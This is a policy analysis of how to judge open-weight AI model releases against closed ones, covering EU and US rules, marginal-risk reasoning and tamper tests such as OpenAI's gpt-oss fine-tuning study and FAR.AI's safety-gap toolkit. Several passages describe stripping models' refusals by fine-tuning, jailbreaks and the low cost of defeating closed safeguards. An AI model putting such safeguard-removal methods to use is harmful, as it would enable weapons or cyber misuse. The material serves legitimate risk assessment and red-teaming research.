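The new model qualifies if it scores no higher than the reference model on tests of general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from negligible error or small gains that add no material risk. The signatory must also foresee no materially different route to harm, and know of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. If the model qualifies, the signatory does not have to commission independent evaluations, provide the free access described above or publish a summary of its report on the model. It still has to keep the risks acceptable and apply appropriate safety measures.

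An open-weight developer would struggle to use a rival's closed model as the reference, because it would need all the information required for a full risk assessment, including that model's weights. It could use a closed model of its own. Suppose a company offers a model through an API, with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, and wants to publish the weights of an equally capable model. The two models' scores would match, but publishing the weights removes the classifiers and lets an attacker fine-tune the model. If the company found the first model's risk acceptable only because of the classifiers, the new model should not qualify.

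An older open-weight model is easier to use as the reference because its weights are already public. But the rule that admits models from before July 2025 does not require anyone to have assessed them. A poorly tested model could in principle become the reference for later ones, as long as there is no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. In such cases, an assessor should ask for evidence about the reference model as well as the comparison with it.

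### When the duty to protect weights ends

Commitment 6 deals with theft, leaks and other unauthorised access. It works in the following steps:

1. The signatory decides which attackers its security must withstand. They must include insiders and capable criminals, whom the European Commission's chapter describes as a group roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and existing tools for cyberattacks.
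2. It applies a list of measures, such as keeping a register of every copy of the weights, encrypting them and limiting how fast data can leave. It may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, if it explains how.
3. It keeps the measures in place until it either makes the weights publicly available for download or securely deletes them.
4. It owes none of this for a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download.

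The fourth step means that one company's release can change the duties of others.

Commitment 6 of the Code covers an unpublished model's weights only while the model is at least as capable as the best downloadable model. This threshold rises whenever a new downloadable model beats the previous best. Suppose four closed models score 80, 90, 100 and 110 on an agreed measure of capability, and the best downloadable model scores 75. All four developers must protect their weights. Another company then publishes a model that scores 105. The company no longer has to protect that model's weights, and the duty also ends for the closed models at 80, 90 and 100. Only the model at 110 still needs protection under the Code.

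If open-weight models continue to trail the leaders by four to six months, as Epoch AI estimated for early 2026, a new leading closed model would lose the Code's protection within about half a year. The exemption applies regardless of who published the open model and whether that developer signed the Code or tested the model properly.

The exemption makes some sense, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. It works less well when models have different strengths. An open-weight model trained without data on hazardous biology could beat an older closed model on most tests and still be much less useful for making a weapon. Stealing the closed model would then add real risk. The Code does not define "inferior" for this case, but according to one of its recitals, every commitment should be interpreted in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk. On that reading,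 the closed model should lose its protection only if the open one is also at least as capable in the dangerous field. The exemption applies only to the Code's commitment, and the Act still requires adequate cybersecurity from providers of models with systemic risk.

When the comparator is an older closed model, Commitment 6 may no longer cover it, so the assessor should look at what its developer had to do when the model was new. Commitment 5 has no such exemption, so a closed developer must keep appropriate safety measures even after someone else has published a more capable model.

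### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure, according to the legislature's digest reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and submit to the state summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use. The law also sets up a channel for reporting serious incidents, protects whistleblowers and imposes civil penalties. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

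The law's wording covers developers who publish weights. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it makes a new model available to a third party. Anyone who downloads a model is a third party. The developer's framework must also describe how it protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfer. As under the EU Code, the framework no longer has to cover this once the weights are public. Mayer Brown's summary mentions no ban on publishing weights.

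New York's law is similar to California's but came later. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the original Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, an amended version that takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the final version covers the same models as California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment identifies "large" developers by their revenue, whereas the original used computing power.

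The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* almost certainly covers open-weight releases, because it defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for ["use, modification, copying, or combination with other software"](S5), which describes what people do with downloaded weights. The law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold, so a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> would be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but would trigger no duties in New York. The fuller duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. A smaller developer of a frontier model must still publish a basic transparency report and report serious incidents.

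New York also limits its security provision to unreleased weights. Unlike Commitment 6, the provision lets developers choose their own security measures, which they must describe and follow, and it still applies after another company's open release.

The Act does not prohibit developers from publishing weights on the grounds that a model is too dangerous. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs, but these conditions are administrative. The Act also requires a developer to comply with its own framework, which could restrict it further. If the framework rules out publishing any model above a certain level of biological capability, publishing one would break the law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Much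 of what New York can enforce therefore depends on what developers commit to in their frameworks.

The New York State Senate's text also limits one defence of open release. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can find in substantially similar form elsewhere, but only if the source is not a foundation model (the broad class that includes today's chatbots). A developer can argue that a textbook already contains the information its model provides, but it cannot use this exclusion by pointing to another company's AI model. Under the EU Code, by contrast, the existence of another downloadable model can remove the duty to secure weights altogether.

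An assessor of a developer that operates in Illinois should also check whether that state's SB 315 covers published weights, when any security duty ends, and whether the bill can stop a release.

### Who has signed, and how far regulators can act

Signing the Code is voluntary. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025) reported in July that Meta, long a leading publisher of open weights, had refused to sign. The Act still applies to Meta. The European Commission warns that providers who don't sign may face more requests for information and for access to test their models, because regulators will know less about how they comply. For companies that do sign, the Commission will focus on whether they keep to the Code and may count that in their favour when setting a fine.

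The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, require safeguards, ask a provider to recall a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By December 2026 it had held these powers for four months, so assessors have had little time to learn from how it uses them.

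Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This later deadline covers most of the open-weight models in use in mid-2025, but not gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published three days after the duties began. New York cannot enforce the RAISE Act until it takes effect in January 2027.

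## Choosing a fair measure of comparison

Suppose an open-weight model is as capable as a closed one but lacks the output classifier that stops the closed model from giving detailed help with biological weapons.

An assessor could compare the two developers' safeguards, what those safeguards achieve, the total risk that remains, or the risk each release adds. The open-weight developer may fail one of these comparisons and pass another with the same model.

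### Four ways to judge a missing classifier

The simplest way to compare developers is to check them against the same list of safeguards. For example, if a closed developer has an output classifier and an open-weight developer doesn't, the open-weight developer fails. An outsider can apply this test without estimating any risks. It works well for a developer's hosted service and for safeguards that publishing the weights doesn't undo, such as capability evaluations. For the published weights, though, it favours closed developers however weak their safeguards are. On FAR.AI's leaderboard, the cost of defeating two leading closed models' safeguards was below $300, yet both models could still pass a checklist. An open-weight developer could also pass by publishing a classifier alongside its weights, although anyone misusing the model would leave the classifier off.

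The assessor could instead decide what the classifier is for, then look for a safeguard that serves the same purpose. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, groups safeguards against malicious users by the claim they support. These claims include that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them before they do unacceptable harm, and that the people with access will not misuse it. After publishing a model's weights, a developer can no longer monitor use or choose who has access. It can still argue that users cannot get dangerous help, for example because it filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and the model never learned it.

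Comparing safeguards by function favours developers that have a real substitute for a classifier, but the result depends on how the assessor describes the classifier's function. Only another classifier can perform the function of "screening replies as the model writes them", while almost any safeguard can perform that of "making the model safer". A reasonable description is "stopping a determined misuser from getting detailed help with a weapon". Even then, data filtering is an imperfect substitute, because it can't alert the developer to attempted misuse or be updated within days, as a classifier can. But filtering still has an effect after a user has copied the model and switched off the other safeguards.

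Under equal residual risk, the assessor compares how much harm is likely after counting all of each developer's safeguards. The missing classifier matters only through its effect on that total, so the developer can compensate in other ways, even by publishing a less capable model. Of the four measures, this is the closest to what the public cares about, but the totals are hard to estimate. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model's residual risk depends largely on whether its safety training survives further training by others, so any estimate should carry wider uncertainty than one for a model behind an API. Matching a careless closed developer's risk also doesn't show that a model is safe.

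Marginal risk is the amount a release adds to existing risk. If people can already download an equally useful model without a classifier, releasing another adds little risk. In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported a high-level consensus that assessors should judge the risks of openness this way, relative to closed models and other technologies. OpenAI's researchers write in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that they gave this comparison more weight for gpt-oss than for earlier releases because a developer can do little after publishing weights.

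A marginal comparison favours developers that release a model after others have published something similar. It gives less support to the common argument for open release that a better closed model already exists, because a closed model is an alternative for misusers only to the extent that they can get past its safeguards.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people make 1,000 attempts to use a model for an attack. With no safeguards, 1% of the attempts would succeed, or 10 on average. None would succeed without a model's help.

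A developer could release this model in three ways:

- **Closed.** Only 5% of attempts get past the refusals and classifiers, which leaves 50 attempts and 0.5 expected successes. Account bans halve that to 0.25.
- **Open, with refusal training only.** Of the people making attempts, 90% can remove the refusals or find a copy from which someone else has removed them. That leaves 900 attempts and 9 expected successes.
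- **Open, with refusal training and filtered data.** The same 90% get past the refusals, but filtering has removed 90% of the model's uplift (the extra chance of success it gives an attacker). Each attempt now has a 0.1% chance, leaving 0.9 expected successes.

Filtering would have to remove about 97% of the uplift to match the closed release, since 9 × (1 − *f*) = 0.25 when *f*, the share removed, is about 0.97.

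Now suppose an older open-weight model is already available. It gives attackers a 0.8% chance of success, and the same 90% of them can strip its refusals, so it already accounts for 7.2 expected successes. Releasing the new model with only refusal training would raise the total to 9, an increase of 1.8. Releasing the filtered model would add nothing, because attackers would do better with the old one.

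| Measure | Open, refusal training only | Open, with filtering as well |
|---|---|---|
| Same measures | Fails, with no enforceable classifier | Fails for the same reason |
| Functional equivalents | Fails, with no substitute | Falls short, with 0.9 successes against 0.5 for the closed release before bans |
| Equal residual risk | Fails, with 9 successes against 0.25 | Fails, with 0.9 against 0.25 |
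| Marginal risk | Adds 1.8 successes | Adds none |

The filtered model fails three of the comparisons and easily passes the marginal one. Its result under functional equivalents depends on which safeguards the filtering has to replace. Filtering would have to remove about 94% of the uplift to match a closed developer's refusals and classifiers, and 97% to make up for the missing bans as well.

These verdicts also depend on how good the closed safeguards are. If 18% of attempts got past the closed model's refusals and classifiers, and bans still halved the successes, the closed release would also leave 0.9. If the closed safeguards were any weaker, the filtered open-weight model would be safer.

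Assessors should apply the marginal measure to closed releases too. In the example, about 25 attempts get past all of the closed developer's safeguards. If those attackers could otherwise have used the old open-weight model, the closed release raises their chance of success from 0.8% to 1% and adds 0.05 expected successes. The open release, whose only safeguard is refusal training, adds 36 times as many, the same ratio as under residual risk. The marginal measure makes both releases look less harmful, but it does not by itself close the gap between them.

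### Estimating marginal risk step by step

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out a six-step method for estimating marginal risk, based on how computer security specialists analyse threats. One of its worked examples is automated vulnerability detection, in which an attacker uses software to find flaws in other software.

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst specifies the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who might do so with what resources. In this case the attackers range from individual hackers to groups with a state's support.
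2. **Describe the risk without open models.** Attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws. They also had a built-in advantage, because they need only one flaw while defenders have to deal with all of them.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Defenders can run the same tools first, pay outsiders who report flaws, and layer their protections so that one failure doesn't expose the whole system.
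4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating this work with open models. Closed developers can monitor use better, but they may not be able to tell an attacker from a legitimate tester.
5. **Consider how defences could adapt.** Language models can help defenders test software more thoroughly and explain what a malicious file does.
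6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis assumes that defenders will keep their better access to the latest tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models will not greatly shift the balance towards attackers.

They concluded that the marginal risk in this case was low, but the method does not always support open release. The same steps gave the opposite result for open image models that people use to make sexual pictures of real people without consent. Those models made the abuse much easier for non-experts, many could run on a phone, and good defences were hard to find.

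The finding on vulnerability detection dates from February 2024, so an assessor should not reuse it today. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes growing evidence that the leading laboratories' models can plan and carry out attacks, especially with lowered safeguards. AISI estimates that open-weight models are only months behind on cyber capability. Both findings are relevant to the evidence in step 4 and the assumptions in step 6.

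The fourth step also requires choosing a baseline. The obvious one is the world as it is, but Kapoor and colleagues also allow a hypothetical one, such as releasing the same model through an API. In the invented example, if no other open-weight model existed, publishing the weights with refusal training only would lead to 8.75 more expected successes than offering the model through an API. If the older open-weight model is available, the difference falls to 1.75, because most people the API blocks can use that model instead. Because marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline, an assessment that doesn't name the baseline is incomplete.

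Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their method. It covers known kinds of misuse but not harms that nobody has thought of. It also can't weigh the added risk against the benefits of publishing or the downsides of not publishing, so it cannot settle a release decision alone.

### When a competitor's release lowers the standard

Closed developers use marginal reasoning too. The version of the *Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI adopted in 2025 covers the case in which another company releases a model with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that field. It must first rigorously confirm that such a release has happened, and it must meet three conditions:

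- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI announced it. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it will often be easy to meet. If the other company has published a model whose refusals anyone can remove, almost any working safeguard is more protective. The condition on overall risk is the real restraint, and OpenAI judges its own compliance with it.

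Competitors' releases also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When its internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from dangerous models that other companies have deployed.

Suppose an open-weight developer publishes a dangerous model with weak safeguards, and a closed developer responds by dropping one of its classifiers. If an assessor then compares the open-weight developer's next model with the closed developer's current practice, the open-weight developer benefits from a standard that its own release helped to lower. The assessor can avoid this by using the closed developer's safeguards from before the change. OpenAI has promised to acknowledge any such change publicly, which makes this easier.

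An assessor should also check which version of the policy applies. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

### The shifting baseline

If the baseline is the world as it is, each release changes the baseline for the next. The invented example can be extended to five successive open-weight models, where the first gives attackers a 0.2% chance of success and each later model adds 0.2 percentage points. Each release adds 1.8 expected successes, so all five would stay under a limit of 2 per release, but together they raise the total from 0 to 9. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this effect, where increases that each seem acceptable add up to a large rise in total risk.

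*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, makes a similar objection to OpenAI's release of gpt-oss. OpenAI published the weights after concluding that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. The paper calls this standard "a moving target" and points out that OpenAI applied it without external oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability and presented no comparable evaluations.

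Defenders of the marginal approach can reply that withholding a model achieves little once the capability is public. If the older model in the example already gave attackers a 1% chance of success, withholding the new one would prevent no attacks. It would still keep the model from researchers and legitimate users, including security teams that want to run it on their own machines.

The reply that a comparable model is already public is sound where that model is as useful to an attacker. The assessor has to test this in the dangerous field itself rather than rely on general scores. The two models must also be about equally easy to obtain, run and strip of safeguards. An older public model can become less useful to attackers over time, as software companies fix the flaws it can find. A new model that finds different flaws then adds more risk than the two models' original scores would suggest.

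The reply is much weaker for a developer that publishes first. That developer may argue that someone else would soon have published a similar model, and the speed with which DeepSeek and Alibaba followed gpt-oss gives this some support. Even so, withholding the model would have delayed access to that capability. Suppose the 1,000 attempts in the example take place over a year and a rival would publish an equally capable model in two months. Withholding a model whose only safeguard is refusal training would then prevent 1.8 × 2/12, or 0.3, expected successes. That would hardly justify a delay if each success were a minor fraud, but it could easily do so if each were an attack with mass casualties, especially if defenders used the two months to prepare.

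An assessor can deal with a moving baseline by also using a fixed one, such as the risk before any open-weight model had the capability in question. The exclusion in New York's RAISE Act works similarly, since it leaves out what other foundation models already provide. But a fixed baseline counts against a developer whose model is no more dangerous than ones people already have. In the example, the added 1.8 is the risk the developer could prevent by withholding the model, while the total of 9 is the risk society faces from all open-weight models together.

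Only the total risk can show that a series of releases has gone too far. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed the appropriate threshold for release. They also tie that threshold to how much risk society can absorb, so better defences could justify a higher one. But no single developer can control the total risk. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

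### Inputs nobody can yet estimate

Comparing residual risks takes fewer inputs than calculating a marginal risk. Let *s* be the share of attempts that get past an open-weight model's refusals and *f* the share of uplift that filtering removes. For the closed model, let *g* be the share that get past its refusals and classifiers and *b* the share of successes that remain after bans. The ratio of open to closed residual risk is then

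*s* × (1 − *f*) / (*g* × *b*).

With the example's figures this is 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.05 × 0.5), or 3.6. The number of attempts and the 1% chance of success cancel out, so the assessor can compare the two releases without knowing either. This works only if both models attract the same number of attempts and are equally useful without safeguards. Serious misusers may avoid a closed service for fear of being caught, which would make the number of attempts unequal. To calculate marginal risk in expected attacks, the assessor does need to know how many people try and how often they succeed with each model.

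The easiest input in the formula to measure is *g*, because red-teamers can count how many of their attacks get past a closed model's safeguards, although real attackers may use different methods. A closed developer has some evidence about *b* from its own enforcement, but it cannot count the misusers it never noticed.

For the open-weight model, *s* depends on who the attackers are. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organisations. Ordinary users can download a copy that someone else has already stripped of its safeguards, so *s* could be close to 100% for a small model that runs on a laptop, and much lower for one that needs a room full of specialised hardware.

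The value of *f* is even harder to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that filtering training data can resist harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. That figure measures resistance to fine-tuning rather than a reduction in successful attacks, so it is not the 90% in the example. If an assessor could say only that filtering removes between 70% and 99% of the uplift, the expected successes with the open-weight model would be between 2.7 and 0.09. The closed model's 0.25 lies inside that range, so the assessor could not say which release was safer.

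Nobody has good figures for the remaining inputs. A closed developer sees some attempts at misuse, but no one can count attempts on downloaded copies. Tests measure how well a model answers questions or completes tasks that resemble parts of an attack, but estimating a real attack's chance of success from those results is mostly a matter of judgement. The same difficulty applies to the existing models that form the baseline. Tse and colleagues find that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with such baselines. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how effective safeguards for open-weight models will be and how much risk these models will add compared with closed ones.

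### Who has to prove equivalence

When the evidence doesn't show which release is safer, the result depends on who bears the burden of proof. British safety law puts much of that burden on the duty-holder. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, if prosecutors prove that an employer did not follow a relevant part of a code of practice approved by the Health and Safety Executive, the court treats the corresponding breach as proved unless it is satisfied that the employer complied by other means. An employer who claims to have done everything reasonably practicable must also prove it.

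American aviation law has a similar rule for aircraft designs. The Federal Aviation Administration can approve a design that does not meet an airworthiness requirement if the manufacturer convinces it that other features compensate and provide an "equivalent level of safety". A manufacturer can instead petition for an exemption, but must then explain why granting one would be in the public interest.

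AI assessors could benefit from making this distinction too. An open-weight developer that says data filtering makes up for a missing classifier is claiming equivalence, and it needs evidence about risk. A developer that says the research benefits of open release are worth some extra risk is asking for something closer to an exemption, and even good evidence for that position does not support a claim of equivalence.

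The aviation rule also requires a decision before the aircraft enters service, which suits a release that nobody can recall.

Discussions of marginal risk often put the burden of proof on critics of a release, whereas safety regimes put it on the developer. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against their own method and found that six had not completed all its steps. They concluded that those studies were not enough on their own to show that open models increase risk, but noted that incomplete studies are not necessarily wrong. An assessor who expects critics to prove the danger would treat this lack of proof as a reason to pass a release, while one who follows the safety regimes would count it against the developer.

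One can reasonably ask critics to prove that a model is dangerous, because nobody can show that it will never help an attacker, and demanding such proof would block releases with large benefits. But before release, the developer is usually the only party with the weights, the training data and the opportunity to test both. Outsiders can test the model thoroughly only once it is public, when it is too late to prevent the release.

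The burden can also vary with the stakes. Tse and colleagues would require the most intensive testing and an independent audit for an open-weight model that exceeds the best closed models, standard evaluations for one that equals them, and lighter checks for one well below them. A small developer publishing a modest model would then need to provide little evidence.

An assessor can ask the developer of a more capable model to publish its case for equivalence. The case would name the missing safeguard, the substitute, the evidence that the substitute works and the baseline for any marginal claim. In the invented example, the developer that filtered its data would have to show that filtering removes about 97% of the uplift even after others have fine-tuned the model. If it could show only 90%, that would be a tenfold reduction in risk but would still leave 3.6 times the closed model's risk.

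## Testing the model as others can modify it

A developer that claims its open-weight model is safe enough to publish has to show that it remains safe enough after other people modify it. Open-weight developers have more often tested the version they publish and reported how often it refuses dangerous requests. OpenAI's paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* points out that this overlooks attackers who modify the model first. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on one set of questions about creating biological threats, the published model scored zero because it refused to answer. A version that OpenAI had trained further scored above the company's estimate of about 20% for human experts.

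An assessor can test a closed model with its safeguards on, because that is how the public uses it. Whatever testers obtain by trying to get past the refusals and classifiers is a fair estimate of what a misuser could obtain. Closed developers still need to know what the model can do without safeguards, since safeguards fail and someone may steal the weights. Some also let customers fine-tune a closed model through an API, and Casper and colleagues cite several papers in which this kind of fine-tuning produced harmful behaviour. A closed developer that sells fine-tuning should test for this too.

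For an open-weight model, a test with the safeguards on covers only the people who use it as published.

### Choosing the adversary

The result of a tampering test depends on the adversary the testers assume. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often leave this adversary unstated or define it inconsistently, which makes their results hard to interpret or compare. Zhang proposes describing the adversary by six attributes and fixing them before the test, much as medical researchers publish a trial's analysis plan before they see the data. Otherwise, a developer could wait until after the test and choose an adversary too weak to defeat the safeguards.

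Sorted under Zhang's six headings, the adversary in OpenAI's gpt-oss study looks like this:

| Attribute | What OpenAI assumed |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Expert in machine learning, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch |
| Prior domain knowledge | Able to collect training data on the harmful subject |
| Organisational capacity | Not stated |
| Operational infrastructure | Strong systems for training models; nothing on laboratories or equipment for an attack |
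| Financial capacity | A computing budget in the millions of dollars |
| Time horizon | Not stated |

OpenAI described someone who can modify a model, which is different from someone who can carry out an attack. For example, a group with $5 million of computing power but no laboratory could modify a model, and someone who has a laboratory but can't train models could download the modified copy. The assessor therefore needs separate profiles for the modifier and the user. The test's budget should be based on the most capable modifier likely to share the result, because a state's intelligence service might do better work but keep it private.

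### What result would stop a release

The developer also has to choose which domains to test, which models to compare against and what result would stop it from publishing the model. OpenAI's policy on severe risks covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The gpt-oss researchers left out self-improvement because they thought the model was far from the danger level and that further training was unlikely to change this. An assessor should expect, at a minimum, tests in every domain where a closed developer needed special safeguards for a similarly capable model.

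OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether an adversary could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance open models' capabilities in biology. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get otherwise.

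The first question suggests a natural point at which to withhold an open-weight model. OpenAI had already released a closed product, ChatGPT Agent, that it was treating as High in biology. If a closed developer adds safeguards when a model reaches a given level, an open-weight model that reaches the same level after tampering poses the same danger without those safeguards. OpenAI did not commit to withholding a model on that basis alone. Its researchers describe the release decision as a broader judgement that also considers threat models and available safeguards.

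A stopping rule gives a developer better grounds for withholding a model than for releasing it. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. If the modified model crosses the threshold, the developer knows it should not publish, but a model that stays below shows only that these testers could not push it past the threshold with this budget.

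### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI's researchers first trained a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate on them close to zero without lowering its scores on general benchmarks. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in one dangerous domain, using the methods OpenAI uses for its own leading models.

For biology, they gave the model a web browser and specialist training data. They compared the resulting model with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

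| Biology test | What it measures | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Know-how that specialists seldom write down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
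| TroubleshootingBench | Working out why an experiment failed | Worse | Clearly better |

OpenAI built the last of these tests for the study. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 protocols they had used in the laboratory. Nobody could find these protocols online, so a model could not have memorised the answers. The modified gpt-oss did well on written questions but fell short of human experts at finding faults in protocols. This weakness is relevant to real danger because a novice who follows written instructions will probably need help when something goes wrong.

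For the comparison with o3, OpenAI used a version without refusals to represent the most an attacker could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. That version is a good yardstick for capability, because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. The comparison does not show that attackers already had all of this help, because public users of o3 had to get past its safeguards.

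The comparison with open-weight models errs in the opposite direction, probably overstating how much gpt-oss improved on them. The researchers did not train the three rivals for dangerous tasks or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This is the safer direction for an error because it works against the developer's argument that its release adds little.

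The cyber tests used five simulated networks and capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI trained the model on 264 of the easier challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. After this training, scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain, and no version of gpt-oss did better than o3. In the simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored zero unless the testers gave it hints.

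The researchers said the gain in cyber was small because removing refusals and adding the browser, which produced much of the improvement in biology, did not help there. The original model had never refused a cyber task, and the browser produced useful information only 4% of the time. Most of the model's failures were general ones, such as managing time badly, mishandling tools or giving up too early. The researchers tried several other ways to raise the scores, but none added more than four percentage points.

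Outsiders had a limited part in the study. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the modified gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and about three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's analysis. SecureBio, the evaluation organisation METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang also gave OpenAI feedback. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group found that gpt-oss did not reach High, and OpenAI made the decision to publish.

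The study concludes that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. It lists several reasons for caution. The researchers' training data was fairly small and left gaps; for instance, it included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The tools they gave the model were basic. They did not try training it on the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data, though doing so might have helped an attacker more than the methods they used. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack, and some scores were uncertain by several percentage points.

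Despite these limits, the study remains a good model for a developer's own test. The researchers assumed a well-funded, skilled adversary, published the comparisons and reported results from before and after the modification. The capability results are now only of historical interest. In August 2025 the researchers wrote that the best models were still well below expert hackers and struggled to complete complex operations, but warned that at the current rate of progress even small open models might reach High. Ten months later Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of AISI's 32-step simulated attack before it stalled. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI and OpenAI used different simulated networks, so the scores are not directly comparable, but open models have clearly moved well beyond what gpt-oss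 could do.

### The safety gap and model size

An outsider with modest resources can run a simpler test. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes free software from FAR.AI that removes a model's safeguards with published techniques and tests the model before and after. The researchers tried it on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (individual weights).

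The toolkit combines two measurements. Accuracy, *a*, is the share of correct answers to nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but test knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Compliance, *c*, is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers instead of refusing. Dombrowski and colleagues multiply them to estimate "effective dangerous capability":

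*E* = *a* × *c*

The safety gap is *E* for the stripped model minus *E* for the published one.

On biology, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy but greatly increased compliance. Most of the published models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while versions without safeguards answered up to 95%. At 95% compliance, the smallest Llama model would score 0.52 and the largest 0.81, whereas most of the published versions scored below 0.05.

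The gap between test results with and without safeguards widens as models grow, because larger models know more and their refusals hide more. If tested only with safeguards on, a model with one billion parameters and one with 405 billion would look about equally safe, although the larger would be far more useful to someone who had removed its safeguards. An assessor who relies on refusal rates will therefore make the biggest mistakes about the most capable models.

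The scores are rough. Each multiple-choice question has four possible answers, so a model that knew nothing would get 25% right by guessing. If it also answered 95% of dangerous requests, its *E* would be 0.24, even though its answers would be worthless. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a model may also be worse at answering a real request for help with a weapon than at answering a harmless question on the same subject. The measure is more useful for comparing a model with its stripped version than for deciding whether either is dangerous.

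The study covered only two model families, and neither had safeguards designed to resist tampering. On a single machine with eight high-end processors, the toolkit can strip safeguards from models of up to about 300 billion parameters. The team therefore had to treat the largest Llama model separately and could not apply one of the two techniques to it.

### Government tests in 2026

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 after its release in June 2026 and rated it as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, with cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The evaluators downloaded the weights and ran them on their own servers, but did not test any version with the built-in safeguards removed. They describe their safeguard results as a lower bound because they measured only how easily someone could misuse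 the model through prompting.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when the testers added a publicly known jailbreak. But it never refused when given ten tasks that required building a working attack on a software flaw. Such tasks look much the same whether a criminal or a security tester is asking. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models in the comparison, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct.

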